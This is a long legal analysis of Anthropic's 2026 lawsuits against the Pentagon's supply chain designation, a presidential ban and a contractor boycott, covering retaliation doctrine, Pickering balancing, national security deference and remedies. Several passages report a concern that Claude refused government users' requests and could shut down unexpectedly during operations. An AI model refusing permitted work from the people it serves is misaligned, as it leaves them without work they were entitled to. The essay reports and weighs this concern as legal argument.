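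Judge Lin did not address this problem directly. She treated the ultimatum as part of the public punishment because Hegseth delivered it "in the midst of extensive media coverage" of Anthropic's criticism. Some evidence supports her view. Amodei had published his essay and given his interview before the meeting, and the government put both in the administrative record as part of the basis for its decision. Michael also cited Amodei's public statements as a reason to distrust the company. A threat can be retaliatory even if it comes with a contractual condition, because an official may choose a harsher threat for a supplier who has embarrassed him.

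The severity of the threat is the best support for that theory. A customer who cannot agree on terms normally goes elsewhere, and Amodei had offered to help the Pentagon do so. Hegseth instead threatened to cut Anthropic off from business that had nothing to do with the contract. Something beyond ordinary purchasing must explain that choice, plausibly resentment of the company's public criticism.

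An explanation at least as plausible is that the Pentagon wanted leverage, both over Anthropic and over its competitors. The Pentagon needed Claude and had no replacement ready for its classified systems, so an ordinary threat to leave would not have been very convincing. A threat to destroy much of Anthropic's business put far more pressure on the company. The Pentagon was also talking to OpenAI and Google about moving their models into classified systems, and Google would have to accept the same "all lawful purposes" term that Anthropic had rejected, according to Axios. If Hegseth had let Anthropic refuse without consequences, he would have had less leverage in those talks. This explains both the severity of the threat and the public example without reference to speech.

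The ultimatum helps the government less with the Presidential Directive. Judge Lin did not list Trump among those at the meeting, and Hegseth could not order other agencies to stop using Claude. The government offered only Trump's post to show what he would have done about a quiet refusal. His complaint about Anthropic's "Terms of Service" is some evidence that the contract mattered to him, but it does not show that he would have imposed a permanent government-wide ban for that reason alone.

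### Whether the question needed a trial

The government would have had to prove at trial that it would have acted anyway, and it made little effort to gather evidence for this. Judge Lin cited only the government's briefs for its central claim about a quiet refusal, and lawyers' arguments are not evidence. Michael submitted two declarations, but Lin described no statement in either that he would have reached the same conclusion without Anthropic's public criticism. Hegseth could have submitted a declaration about his own reasons. At trial, this lack of evidence might well have been enough for Anthropic to win.

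To avoid summary judgment, the government only needed evidence from which a reasonable factfinder could accept its defense, and it did not have to produce that evidence itself. Heck's account is enough, because a factfinder could reasonably believe that Hegseth meant it when he said on 24 February that he would impose the punishment if Anthropic refused the term, and that he then did exactly that. Judge Lin had to draw justifiable inferences in the government's favor, yet she resolved the ambiguous filing, the continued negotiations and the ultimatum against it.

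Judge Lin's conclusion is therefore hardest to defend for the Supply Chain Designation, which Hegseth had threatened most explicitly and had some statutory power to impose. The D.C. Circuit later found that Anthropic's refusal, not its advocacy, had caused the parallel Section 4713 designation. That disagreement suggests that reasonable people can read this chronology differently, though it does not prove Judge Lin wrong.

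Both sides had asked Judge Lin for summary judgment, a decision on the written record, and according to the LessWrong account, the case had no factual disputes for a jury. But a party can ask for summary judgment without accepting its opponent's version of the facts, and a court normally has to assess each side's request separately. Because Anthropic was seeking court orders and not damages, Judge Lin would probably have decided the facts herself even at a trial.

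A short trial without a jury, perhaps on the same documents, might have given Anthropic a more secure victory. Appeals courts usually accept a trial judge's findings about motive unless they are clearly wrong, even when the evidence could support another view, but they review a summary judgment without that deference. The government can therefore argue on appeal that the ultimatum alone created a genuine dispute about whether Hegseth would have treated a quieter company the same way, without having to persuade the judges that he would have.

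## Evidence of harm and chilled speech, and the relief ordered

The government contested nearly everything about its motive, but it did not dispute that its actions were harsh enough to deter speech. The test is objective, so the question is whether the actions would deter a speaker of ordinary firmness, even if Anthropic itself kept talking. The Ninth Circuit explained in *Mendocino Environmental Center v. Mendocino County* (1999) that officials could otherwise escape liability whenever the critic they punished was unusually determined.

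The threshold is also fairly low. Judge Lin took the test from *Arizona Students' Association*. In that case, Arizona's university regents stopped collecting a small student fee for an association that had campaigned for a ballot measure to fund education, and the Ninth Circuit held that the association could sue for retaliation. A ban on all federal business and a boycott by military contractors are far more severe.

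Evidence of actual harm still mattered because Anthropic also sought a permanent injunction, which required it to show an injury that money could not adequately repair.

### Events and forecasts

The challenged actions were in full force for only about five weeks, from 27 February until the preliminary injunction took effect in early April. According to the August ruling by the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, defense contractors began reviewing their reliance on Claude in that period, and many wanted to end it. One partner with a multi-million-dollar annual Anthropic contract switched to a competitor's model for its work for the Food and Drug Administration, an agency with no military role. The court also said that more than a hundred business customers contacted Anthropic about the government's actions, and that investors raised similar concerns.

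Federal agencies moved just as fast. An internal State Department message told staff to "cancel everything with Anthropic ASAP". The National Nuclear Security Administration, which maintains the country's nuclear weapons, sent the company stop-work orders. The day after Trump's post, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission refused a request to authorize a Claude model.

The agencies' own files document what the agencies did. The evidence about customers comes mainly from Anthropic's sworn declarations, including the description of customers' "deep fear, confusion, and doubt". An anxious inquiry does not show that a customer cancelled, and the only specific loss of private business that Judge Lin described was the switch at the FDA partner.

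The largest figures are Anthropic's own forecasts. The company estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defense contractors and other Pentagon-related clients, and that its total revenue for 2026 would fall by "multiple billions of dollars". It assumed that the restrictions would stay in place and that it could do no business with federal agencies or defense contractors. The 100 percent figure follows almost directly from that assumption, since a company that cannot sell to defense contractors earns nothing from them. The main uncertainty is how many contractors would have obeyed a boycott that the government's own lawyer said had no legal effect.

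Amodei had sounded much calmer in public, writing on 5 March that the formal designation would not affect the "vast majority" of customers. He read it as covering only the use of Claude directly in Pentagon contracts. His statement is consistent with the forecast because it addressed only the narrowest of the government's measures, but it suggests that most of the predicted loss depended on the boycott and the president's ban. Judge Lin accepted the forecast as unrebutted, since the government offered no evidence against it.

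### Whether anyone else would keep quiet

Anthropic's lost sales show how costly the punishment was. Judge Lin relied on friend-of-the-court briefs as evidence of its effect on other people's speech. In one, trade associations for government contractors described "contracts terminated, partnerships frozen, workflows thrown into disarray". The same words appear in *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), which TechNet and three other technology industry groups filed in the D.C. Circuit. According to that brief, contractors had spent weeks studying social media posts and official statements that kept changing to work out whether they had to rebuild products made with Claude's help. The groups predicted that technology companies would reconsider whether selling to the government was worth the risk.

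This is good evidence of disruption but weaker evidence of chilled speech. A contractor that drops Claude to keep its Pentagon work may have had no opinion to suppress. The associations' more relevant point was that their members feared similar treatment, without any findings or process. That fear gives a company a reason to avoid criticizing the Pentagon in public, but just as good a reason to accept whatever contract terms the Pentagon proposes. It therefore does not show whether the government was punishing public criticism or the refusal of its terms.

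In a brief, 38 employees of major AI companies addressed speech more directly, writing that the government's actions would chill "professional debate" among the people who best understand how AI could be misused. They know the field, and some may work for companies that want Pentagon contracts. But they were predicting how their colleagues would behave, and by joining a public brief they showed that they were still willing to speak. In its March opinion, the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California (2026) had similarly counted the chilling of open discussion about AI safety among the harms to the public.

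Friend-of-the-court briefs are arguments, not sworn testimony, and Judge Lin used them only to reinforce her conclusion. She did not need a witness who had kept quiet out of fear, because the government had not disputed the chilling element.

### The reply that Anthropic kept speaking and growing

The government did use Anthropic's success against it on other issues. In the due process dispute, government lawyers cited April and June reports of Anthropic's revenue growth to argue that the designation had not damaged the company's reputation. To oppose an injunction, they wrote that Anthropic "continues to speak freely", that its valuation had risen and that it still had its federal contracts.

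Judge Lin answered that all of this reflected the preliminary injunction, which had restored the status quo, so growth after March revealed little about what would happen if the government could enforce its actions. She also thought sales figures could not change the meaning of officially calling a company an adversary and a risk to national security.

Her answer is convincing about most of the business harm, because customers have little reason to obey a boycott that a court has suspended, but it is less convincing about speech. Amodei published his statement on 5 March and Anthropic sued four days later, while all the challenged actions were in force, so the injunction cannot explain why the company kept speaking in those first weeks. The better answer is that the chill test does not depend on how Anthropic reacted.

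The injunction also never fully restored the status quo, because it did not cover the parallel Section 4713 designation. In April, MeriTalk, a news site about government technology, reported that Anthropic was excluded from Pentagon contracts but could still work with other agencies. The company's later growth therefore came while one of the government's sanctions was still in force, which Judge Lin did not mention when she explained the relief. This growth weakens any claim that losing Pentagon work alone would cripple Anthropic. It is much weaker evidence about the effects of the government-wide ban and the boycott, which would have cut off far more customers.

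### The D.C. Circuit's remark about chilled speech

On 8 April, the D.C. Circuit wrote that Anthropic had not shown "that its speech has been chilled" during the litigation. The judges said they were not considering the merits, although MeriTalk reported the statement as a rejection of the company's free speech claim.

Anthropic had asked the judges for a stay, which would have suspended the Section 4713 designation until they decided the case. An applicant for a stay must show, among other things, that it would otherwise suffer irreparable harm in the meantime. The judges therefore had to consider what Anthropic itself stood to lose over the next few months, so it mattered whether the company was still speaking. Judge Lin had to decide whether the punishment would deter an ordinary speaker, which a company can prove even if it has kept speaking itself.

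The D.C. Circuit accepted that Anthropic would probably suffer some irreparable harm, because it could not recover lost income from the government if it won. But the judges considered the harm mainly financial and its size unclear. They pointed to signs that the dispute had been good for business, including Amodei's remark to his staff that Anthropic was "#2 in the App store now!" They denied the stay because they thought the military's interests outweighed the company's.

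The two courts disagree about what counts as irreparable harm, which affects the injunction rather than the chill element. Judge Lin followed *Riley's American Heritage Farms v. Elsasser* (2022), in which the Ninth Circuit said that losing a constitutional right is "unquestionably" an irreparable injury, so Anthropic did not have to show that it had stopped speaking out. The D.C. Circuit looked for a practical effect on the company's speech, found none, and counted only the financial harm. A higher court that took this approach could still uphold Judge Lin's injunction, but it would have to rely much more on Anthropic's revenue forecast.

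### Why she ordered two remedies

Judge Lin set out the relief in a separate order. According to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, she declared that the challenged actions violated the First Amendment, due process and the Administrative Procedure Act. She set aside the Supply Chain Designation and returned the matter to the Pentagon. She also set aside the boycott and other agencies' actions carrying out the president's ban, and permanently barred the government from implementing, enforcing or giving effect to the directives.

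The government objected that a court cannot issue a declaration against the president. Judge Lin replied that Trump was not a defendant.

The government also wanted her to send the designation back to the Pentagon but leave it in force while the department corrected its mistakes. Courts occasionally allow this when the errors are minor or when cancelling a decision would cause serious disruption. In *California Communities Against Toxics v. EPA* (2012), the Ninth Circuit left a decision in place partly because cancelling it might have led to regional blackouts.

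Nine days earlier, on 18 August, the D.C. Circuit had decided a more closely comparable case. It ruled for Hesai, a technology company that the Pentagon had listed as a "Chinese military company", but left the listing in force. Judge Lin distinguished that case because the D.C. Circuit had found only procedural errors. In her view, correcting the procedure could not fix the government's actions against Anthropic, because the company did not meet the legal definition of a supply chain risk and Hegseth had no power to order a boycott at all.

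Judge Lin then explained why she was adding an injunction. In *Monsanto v. Geertson Seed Farms* (2010), the Supreme Court had suggested that a court should not issue an injunction if setting aside the agency's decision is enough. Judge Lin assumed that this rule applied, but held that setting aside the designation and the boycott was not enough because it would give Anthropic no relief from the Presidential Directive, which agencies could start carrying out again.

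This reasoning is especially important for the five agencies, including NASA and the Department of Health and Human Services, that had taken steps against Claude without reaching a final decision. Only the injunction restrains them, because Judge Lin had no final decision to set aside. The order's one small exception is the Federal Housing Finance Agency when it acts as conservator of the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac. The government had argued that the law forbids an order restraining the agency in that role, and Anthropic never responded.

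Judge Lin also wrote that an injunction would guard against further retaliation. That may be optimistic. The Clearinghouse describes the order as forbidding the government from carrying out the existing directives, so Anthropic might have to sue again if officials punished it in some new way.

The judge was unpersuaded by any government argument that it had already stopped the challenged conduct, because it was still defending its actions in court and had refused to agree to an order against them. She saw no evidence that the actions would prevent any specific security risk, and thought the public would suffer if others became afraid to speak.

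The permanent injunction took effect without the seven-day delay that she had allowed in March.

### What the Pentagon may still do

The Pentagon may still end its contracts with Anthropic by lawful means, and it was already replacing Claude. Michael said in June that the Pentagon had completed about two-thirds of its move to other suppliers, according to MeriTalk, and that it was putting models from OpenAI and Google on its classified networks.

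Because Judge Lin returned the designation to the Pentagon, the department could in principle try again. It would have to follow the steps it skipped, including considering milder measures. It would also need real evidence that Anthropic was an adversary that might sabotage the Pentagon's systems, and she had found none in the department's file.

The Section 4713 designation, while in force, barred Pentagon contractors from using Claude in their work for the department, so the Pentagon had less need for a new finding. The August ruling helped Anthropic mainly with other customers. Civilian agencies could use Claude again without defying the president's order, and defense contractors could use it for business unrelated to the Pentagon without fear of Hegseth's boycott.

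## How the judge weighed national security and the government's role as customer

The government also argued that even if officials acted partly because of Anthropic's speech, they had good enough reasons. They were choosing a supplier for military systems, and courts give the government more leeway when it acts as a customer and when it protects national security. In the August ruling, Judge Lin held that Pickering balancing, the more lenient test for the government as a customer, did not apply to what the government had done. She applied it anyway, in case a higher court disagreed, and still ruled for Anthropic.

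### What the government stood to gain from Pickering

The test is named after *Pickering v. Board of Education*, a 1968 Supreme Court case. A public agency has work to do, so it may restrict its employees' speech in ways it could not restrict anyone else's. A court weighs the employee's interest in speaking on public matters against the agency's interest in running its services well.

The U.S. Supreme Court extended the test to contractors in *Board of County Commissioners v. Umbehr* (1996). Umbehr hauled trash for Wabaunsee County, Kansas. He criticized the county commissioners at their meetings and in local newspapers, accusing them of mismanaging taxpayers' money and breaking the state's open meetings law. The commissioners voted two to one to end his contract.

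The county argued that contractors had no First Amendment protection at all. It said that a government cannot supervise a contractor's daily work, so it has a greater need for someone it trusts. Umbehr wanted the county to have to pass the strictest test, which required showing that its action was narrowly tailored to a compelling interest. The U.S. Department of Justice filed a brief on Umbehr's side, arguing that the Constitution prohibited the retaliation and that Pickering balancing did not apply on those facts. Thirty years later, the department's lawyers asked Judge Lin to apply that balancing to Anthropic.

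The justices chose Pickering balancing as a compromise, but only for cases in which the government uses "contractual power". They wrote that the county would have had to pass the strict test if it had used "sovereign power" against Umbehr as a citizen.

The choice of test mattered because Pickering balancing could give the government another defense besides the same-decision defense. Officials can also win under that test by showing that their legitimate interests outweigh the speaker's. *Umbehr* requires courts to give "substantial deference" to the government's reasonable view of those interests. The government could therefore win on national security even if it lost on motive.

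### Customer or sovereign

Judge Lin noted that the earlier contractor cases were about ending contracts or refusing to award them. The government went much further against Anthropic. Trump permanently barred it from working with any federal agency, and Hegseth told military contractors to drop it even for business unrelated to the government. Lin also thought officials had publicly labeled Anthropic an adversary to make an example of it. She considered this closer to regulating an industry than to managing a supplier, because making an example of one company is a way to change how others behave.

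Judge Lin drew on *Engquist v. Oregon Dept. of Agriculture* (2008), a U.S. Supreme Court case in which a public employee claimed unequal treatment. A summary by the American Association of University Professors, *Engquist v. Oregon Department of Agriculture*, quotes the justices' distinction between a government that regulates "as lawmaker" and one that manages its own operations "as proprietor". The government won that case because it was acting as an employer. Judge Lin used the same distinction against the government, since no agency needs to control its contractors' unrelated business to run itself well.

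The boycott is the easiest measure to classify as the act of a sovereign rather than a customer, and Harlow, the government's lawyer, nearly conceded this. According to *Dispatch from Anthropic v. Department of War Summary Judgment*, Harlow said that forbidding Bank of America to use Claude for code unrelated to government contracts would be an exercise of sovereign power. Read literally, Hegseth's post imposed that ban on every company that does business with the military. Harlow avoided conceding the point by insisting that no boycott existed, because Hegseth had no power to impose one.

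Judge Lin also asked about a hypothetical company that sells surveillance drones to the government but refuses to make lethal ones. The government responds with billboards that call the company and its chief executive "enemies of the state" and warn others not to deal with the company. Harlow answered that ending the company's contract would fall under Pickering, but that the billboards came closer to regulation.

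However, when the judge asked about terminating a contract to deter a wider audience, Parloff reported, Harlow said that Pickering still covered a message to other contractors. He had a point, because every retaliatory firing warns the victim's colleagues. If wanting to deter others meant the government was acting as a sovereign rather than a customer, courts would seldom use Pickering balancing. The aim of making a public example of Anthropic is therefore the weakest of Judge Lin's reasons, except where the warning was aimed at companies' private business.

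Trump's ban is harder to classify than the boycott. The government could describe it as a very large customer deciding to stop buying from one supplier. Judge Lin listed *Riley's American Heritage Farms* as an ordinary contracting case, even though the public body there had adopted a policy of not patronizing a business, as well as ending a contract. But a permanent exclusion from all federal work is also a legal disability, which the government normally imposes through debarment, a formal process with notice and a chance to respond. Her view of the ban is reasonable, though a higher court could disagree.

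The judge assessed all the challenged actions together, so she did not have to classify the Supply Chain Designation separately. Without the two posts, the designation would look much more like a contracting decision. It concerns what the Pentagon buys for its own national security systems, and private companies also refuse parts from suppliers they distrust, even when the parts would come through a subcontractor. Mongan, Anthropic's lawyer, replied that the designation was an unprecedented use of a national security power. The designation also carries an official finding that the supplier is a potential saboteur, which harms the supplier more than losing a sale.

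Still, a court that considered the designation separately could well apply Pickering to it. Judge Lin's alternative holding therefore matters most for that measure.

### Weighing the government's interest

Under Pickering, Anthropic had to show that it spoke on a matter of public concern and that its speech was a substantial or motivating factor in the government's action. Judge Lin had already found both. The government then had to show that its legitimate interests outweighed Anthropic's right to speak.

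The government argued that the Pentagon no longer trusted Anthropic because the company had questioned its position on AI, kept its own usage restrictions, and been involved in the incidents at the CDC and during a military operation. The Pentagon therefore saw "a substantial risk" that Anthropic would interfere with military operations or subvert national security systems, and the government said it had acted to prevent that harm.

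Judge Lin accepted that national security is an important interest, but she found that banning Claude from agencies with no security role and from contractors' unrelated business went far beyond what the risk justified. The government offered no evidence that it needed such broad measures to stop Anthropic from supplying a corrupted model.

This is her best argument, because it holds even if the Pentagon was right to distrust Anthropic. An official who feared sabotage would want Claude out of weapons systems but have little reason to care whether a defense contractor used it to answer customers' questions.

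The argument from breadth is much weaker against the designation, which applied to the systems that a saboteur would attack. On the designation, Judge Lin relied mainly on the lack of any "articulable basis" for believing that Anthropic had tried to interfere with the Pentagon's operations or planned to. She also cited the Pentagon's errors about the technology and the conduct that seemed inconsistent with a real fear of the company.

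In her analysis of section 3252, Judge Lin called it an "inferential leap" to fear secret sabotage because Anthropic had openly insisted on its terms. That criticism is fair, because a company that announces what it will not agree to gives its customer little reason to expect deceit, even if the refusal is a reason to choose another supplier.

However, a customer does not normally have to prove its suspicions, and an agency may sensibly drop a supplier over doubts it could never prove in court. In *Umbehr*, the justices thought the county's argument about trust had some merit. Judge Lin answered that the Pentagon could remove Claude under ordinary purchasing rules, with Anthropic's help, so it had to justify only the additional harm that the designation caused.

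The government replied that ordinary rules would not protect it if Anthropic became a subcontractor. Judge Lin noted that the Michael Memo had not mentioned this problem, and she quoted a regulation that restricts subcontracts with companies the government has debarred or suspended. The regulation does not fully resolve the problem, because it exempts commercially available off-the-shelf products, which might include the ordinary version of Claude, and the government would first have to start a debarment or suspension. But nobody at the Pentagon had recorded why milder measures would fail, so Judge Lin had no explanation to defer to.

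### When criticism is the reason for distrust

The Pentagon distrusted Anthropic partly because the company had criticized it. This complicates Pickering balancing, because if officials may punish a critic whenever the criticism makes them distrustful, the First Amendment protects only critics they still trust. Before the hearing, Judge Lin asked the lawyers in writing whether such a rule would "eviscerate" free speech protections. Harlow said it would not, because the government would always need supporting facts.

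She tested Harlow's answer with what she thought was an easy case, asking whether the government would violate the First Amendment if it ended a contract solely to stop public criticism of the president. He would not say outright that it would. In her ruling, she quoted him as "reticent to offer" a yes or no and unwilling to "foreclose a potential argument" in a later case.

Harlow sounds less evasive in the two accounts of the hearing. According to Parloff, he also said that the Supreme Court had never recognized a pure dislike of criticism as a legitimate interest. In the LessWrong account, he said that the government would find it hard to meet its burden. Both remarks come close to the yes the judge wanted.

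She then asked Harlow what would happen if the government ended the defense contracts of everyone who had ever criticized the president, on the ground that such people might be anti-American and could not be trusted. Harlow said that Pickering would still apply and that the result would depend on the facts the government could present. His test would therefore let the government try to justify ending all those contracts, though he insisted that merely stating its distrust would not be enough.

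Judge Lin replied that precedent already ruled out the argument. She quoted *Rosenblatt v. Baer* (1966), in which the Supreme Court placed criticism of government "at the very center" of protected discussion. The towing case, *O'Hare*, is more directly relevant. There the Court held that a government may not coerce a contractor's political support without "some justification beyond dislike of the individual's political association". That rule forbids ending a contract purely to silence criticism, but it doesn't settle a case in which officials claim distrust, because they will present the distrust as the additional justification. A judge then has to ask what grounds for distrust remain once the criticism is set aside. In Anthropic's case, they were the refusal of the contract term, the question about a military operation and the trouble at the CDC.

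### How much deference she gave

Judge Lin wrote that the government is "certainly owed deference" on national security, but that its case failed "under even a deferential review". She said she would reach the same result on whether Anthropic met the legal definition of a supply chain risk even if she gave the government "maximum deference".

The judge would not let the government decide what the First Amendment means, or accept a prediction of sabotage unsupported by facts. To show that deference has limits, she quoted the U.S. Supreme Court's statement in *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010) that security concerns "do not warrant abdication of the judicial role". She cited *Twitter v. Garland*, a 2023 Ninth Circuit decision, for the same principle. She then asked whether the government's measures were a "reasonable and effective" way to serve its interest, a test she took from *Edgar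 v. Haines*, a 2021 Fourth Circuit decision. That test is much less demanding than narrow tailoring, but she held that no reasonable factfinder could find that the measures met it.

*Humanitarian Law Project* is an awkward case for Anthropic to rely on, because the government won it. A federal law makes it a crime to give material support, including training and expert advice, to foreign terrorist organizations. The plaintiffs wanted to teach the Kurdistan Workers' Party (PKK), a militant group fighting Turkey, how to use international law to settle disputes peacefully. The Supreme Court upheld the ban on that teaching, accepting the view of Congress and the State Department that even peaceful help could free up a group's resources for violence and make the group look legitimate.

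Immediately after the passage that Judge Lin quoted, the U.S. Supreme Court warned that courts' "lack of competence" is "marked" when they have to draw factual inferences about national security. The dissenters had wanted specific evidence that the plaintiffs' teaching would support terrorist attacks. The majority called that "a dangerous requirement" and said that officials trying to prevent a harm must often rely on "informed judgment rather than concrete evidence".

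The government can cite those sentences against the judge's reasoning. It was also trying to prevent a future harm, and she faulted it for having no articulable basis to expect one.

But the justices had much more to defer to than the judge in Anthropic's case did. Congress had made formal findings about terrorist groups, and a State Department official had explained in an affidavit how such groups use outside support. The PKK's insurgency had killed more than 22,000 people. The judge had a memorandum that Anthropic's negotiating opponent wrote in one business day, and Anthropic had no record of sabotage.

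In *Today's Court Decision on The Material Support Statute*, the constitutional scholar Rick Pildes (2010) read the ruling in the earlier case as deference to a policy on which Congress and the executive had agreed. Congress had not agreed to the measures against Anthropic. It gave the Pentagon a narrow power to exclude suppliers, with safeguards that Hegseth skipped, and no statute authorized his boycott. According to the LessWrong account, Congress was considering a bill in July that would bar the Pentagon from designating a domestic company for declining contract terms.

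The justices also thought it most important that the law did not restrict independent advocacy. The plaintiffs could still campaign for Kurdish rights on their own, but could not coordinate with the PKK. Amodei's essay, interview and public statement were all independent advocacy. *Humanitarian Law Project* therefore offers very little support for punishing what he said in public, though it does substantially support the government's prediction about sabotage.

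### The precedent that most helps the government

The most difficult precedent for Anthropic is the Ninth Circuit's *American Federation of Government Employees v. Trump* (2026), because it binds Judge Lin and concerns the same president, the same kind of claim and the same defense. In March 2025, Trump issued an executive order that removed collective bargaining rights from workers at many federal agencies. A statute lets the president do this at agencies whose main work is intelligence, investigation or national security, if he finds bargaining there incompatible with national security. Six unions representing about 800,000 employees sued, arguing that Trump was punishing them for their lawsuits and public criticism.

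The order itself was neutral, but in an accompanying fact sheet the White House accused certain unions of having "declared war on President Trump's agenda" and noted that the largest described itself as "fighting back". It also promised that Trump would work with cooperative unions but would not tolerate "mass obstruction". A district judge relied heavily on this language when he blocked the order with a preliminary injunction.

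The Ninth Circuit reversed him. The three judges assumed that the unions could show retaliation, but held that Trump would have issued the order anyway. They found that the fact sheet, read as a whole, mainly described how union contracts interfered with security work. Guidance issued the same day by the government's personnel office gave examples, such as contract terms that made it harder to dismiss poor performers. The judges gave the president some deference and refused to read the fact sheet "in the worst possible light".

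Judge Lin wrote that Anthropic's case "bears no resemblance" to the union case, for two reasons. The hostile words about the unions were stray remarks in talking points, whereas Trump and Hegseth put their hostile words about Anthropic into the directives. The union order also had a legitimate national security basis, but she found none for the sweeping measures against Anthropic.

The first of these reasons is sound but resolves little. The appeals judges were willing to assume that the fact sheet showed some hostility to speech, but the government still won. In his post about Anthropic, Trump also raised national security, accusing the company of endangering troops. A court that read his post as generously as the Ninth Circuit read the fact sheet could find a security purpose in it.

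The more important difference is that the ban on Anthropic lacked a legitimate basis. Congress had given Trump the power to exclude agencies from bargaining, and nearly every president since 1978 had used it. The government also had documents from the day of the order that explained how bargaining caused problems, whereas for the ban on Anthropic it had only the president's post.

However, the Ninth Circuit rejected an argument much like Judge Lin's point about breadth. The unions argued that the order must be retaliatory because it covered agencies with no real security role and made suspicious exceptions. The judges answered that a president might have various reasons for drawing the lines as he did, and that they need not adopt "the most jaundiced, retaliatory account". The government could make the same argument about a ban that reaches the National Endowment for the Arts. It would be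 weaker there than in the union case, because a statute let Trump choose which agencies to exclude from bargaining, but he identified no similar power to ban a supplier everywhere.

The designation is the measure that most resembles the union order, so "no resemblance" is too strong a description of it. Hegseth's formal letter was neutral, he acted under a security statute, and the supporting memorandum mixed security concerns with complaints about hostile speech. Judge Lin can still distinguish the designation from the union order, because Hegseth did not follow the statute and Michael's main technical claim was wrong.

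John Owens, one of the three appeals judges, wrote a separate opinion that helps each side. He warned that rulings on preliminary injunctions may give "little guidance" about the final outcome because the evidence can change, a point Anthropic could use to limit the precedent. He also repeated the Ninth Circuit's rule that whether officials would have acted anyway is "purely a question of fact". That supports the government's complaint that Judge Lin should not have resolved it on summary judgment.

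### Predictions about opaque AI in wartime

The government's best argument for deference combines these precedents with a point Harlow had stressed at the hearing, that AI models are opaque. If the Pentagon cannot fully inspect a model, the model's safety depends partly on the honesty of the people who trained it. Michael was writing during active military operations, when a mistake could get people killed. On this argument, the Pentagon could not wait for proof of sabotage, and a judge has no special skill in deciding which AI company a commander should trust.

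Judge Lin answered that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than its competitors' and that many defense suppliers could hide something in an update if they wanted to. This does not fully address the argument. If every model is equally opaque, the main difference between them is how trustworthy their suppliers are, and the Pentagon has good reason to consider that.

The judge's better reply was that she doubted the Pentagon had made a real prediction at all. The Supreme Court told judges to respect *informed* judgment. Michael's judgment rested partly on a mistaken belief that Anthropic could interfere with a model already in use, and two days after recording that judgment he told Amodei that a contract was close. A judge doesn't need military expertise to ask whether an official believed what he wrote. Courts often decide whether someone was sincere, but usually after hearing from witnesses,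 and neither Michael nor Hegseth testified at a trial.

Her deference analysis is therefore weaker for the designation than for the other measures. If Michael sincerely feared a corrupted update, the government has a serious argument under *Humanitarian Law Project* that she should have deferred to his judgment about what belonged in military systems. But even complete deference to that fear would not justify the boycott, because a corrupted model in a contractor's unrelated private business poses no evident danger to a military operation.

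## Why the D.C. Circuit rejected the free speech claim

Hegseth signed two supply chain findings against Anthropic under different laws on 3 March 2026, both based largely on the Michael Memo. Judge Lin had the power to review only one. The D.C. Circuit reviewed the other, the Section 4713 designation, and upheld it on 25 September by two votes to one. The majority found that Hegseth had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, and saw no causal link between the designation and the company's speech.

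### A broader law with its own court

The Section 4713 designation rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, which the Yale Journal on Regulation's blog, Notice & Comment, described as rarely used. The law lets an agency head bar a supplier from the agency's contracts and stop other contractors from using that supplier in their work for the agency. The agency head must first make the same written findings that Section 3252 requires.

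The two laws define a supply chain risk differently. Section 3252 concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or "otherwise subvert" a national security system. Section 4713, as quoted by the D.C. Circuit, covers the risk that "any person" may sabotage or "otherwise manipulate" an information technology product "so as to surveil, deny, disrupt, or otherwise manipulate" how it works. Section 4713 can therefore cover a supplier that is not an adversary, and conduct that manipulates a product without subverting anything.

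Section 4713 also entitles a supplier to notice and a chance to respond before the agency acts. The agency head may delay both for an urgent national security reason, but must provide them as soon as practicable afterwards. Hegseth used that exception.

A supplier has 60 days after receiving notice to petition the D.C. Circuit, and the law bars every other court from reviewing the action. Anthropic therefore filed a petition in Washington the same day it sued in San Francisco. On 3 June, after the company responded to the Pentagon's reasons, Hegseth refused to reconsider. Anthropic then filed a second, "protective" petition (Foretek, 2026, *Anthropic Files Protective Appeal Of Pentagon Designation*), presumably in case the refusal counted as a new decision with its own deadline. The court combined the two petitions later that month.

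### The April order

Anthropic asked the D.C. Circuit in March to suspend the designation while the case went on. Judges Karen LeCraft Henderson, Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao refused on 8 April. According to the Clearinghouse's summary of the D.C. Circuit case, they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against "judicial management of how, and through whom," the Pentagon obtains vital AI technology during a war. They thought the second harm was worse but agreed to hear the case quickly.

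That comparison somewhat exaggerates what Anthropic asked for. Suspending the designation would have stopped the Pentagon from enforcing one formal exclusion, but officials could still have chosen other suppliers instead of Claude in the ordinary way. The judges had a better point about contractors. Without the designation, the Pentagon might have had to find out which contractors used Claude and negotiate with each one.

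The April order also contained a hint of the later ruling. The judges described Anthropic's refusal as "[t]he impetus for the determination", as quoted in The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026). This was background, and they did not decide the free speech claim, but all three judges, including Henderson, signed the order.

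The panel divided at the hearing on 19 May. Bloomberg Government reported that Katsas and Rao, both Trump appointees, questioned whether they could second-guess Hegseth, while Henderson saw no evidence of malice on Anthropic's part.

### The restrictions inside Claude

In San Francisco, the government argued that Anthropic might secretly corrupt a future version of Claude. The D.C. Circuit relied instead on the restrictions that Anthropic openly places on the model. Katsas, writing for himself and Rao in September, said that the company "encodes restrictions into Claude" and that these had more than once stopped it from doing what government users asked.

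Katsas described how Anthropic builds in those restrictions. It has blocked Claude outright from some tasks, such as making chemical or nuclear weapons, and it trains the model to follow Claude's constitution. Katsas quoted Amodei's view that this training gives Claude an "identity, character, values, and personality". Amodei meant this as a strength, but a military customer may reasonably wonder whether a model with values will refuse an order.

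Katsas concluded that Anthropic's training fits the broad definition in section 4713 because the company, by shaping what Claude will do, manipulates the product to deny some of its functions. The judges had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions", but held that the definition "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), a detailed account on the small AI news site Bot Mutiny.

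On that reading, Anthropic's sworn evidence that it has no remote kill switch did not help it much. Katsas answered that the Pentagon would need new versions of Claude, because it "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber". He also said that Anthropic's training determines how each new version behaves. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quoted his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing military operations to fail.

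This danger is much easier to prove than secret sabotage, because everyone agrees that Claude refuses some requests. But it may not be specific to Anthropic, since other leading developers also train their models to refuse certain tasks. On Katsas's interpretation, many of the Pentagon's AI suppliers could meet the definition. The refusals at the CDC, which Judge Lin discussed, involved only the commercial version of Claude.

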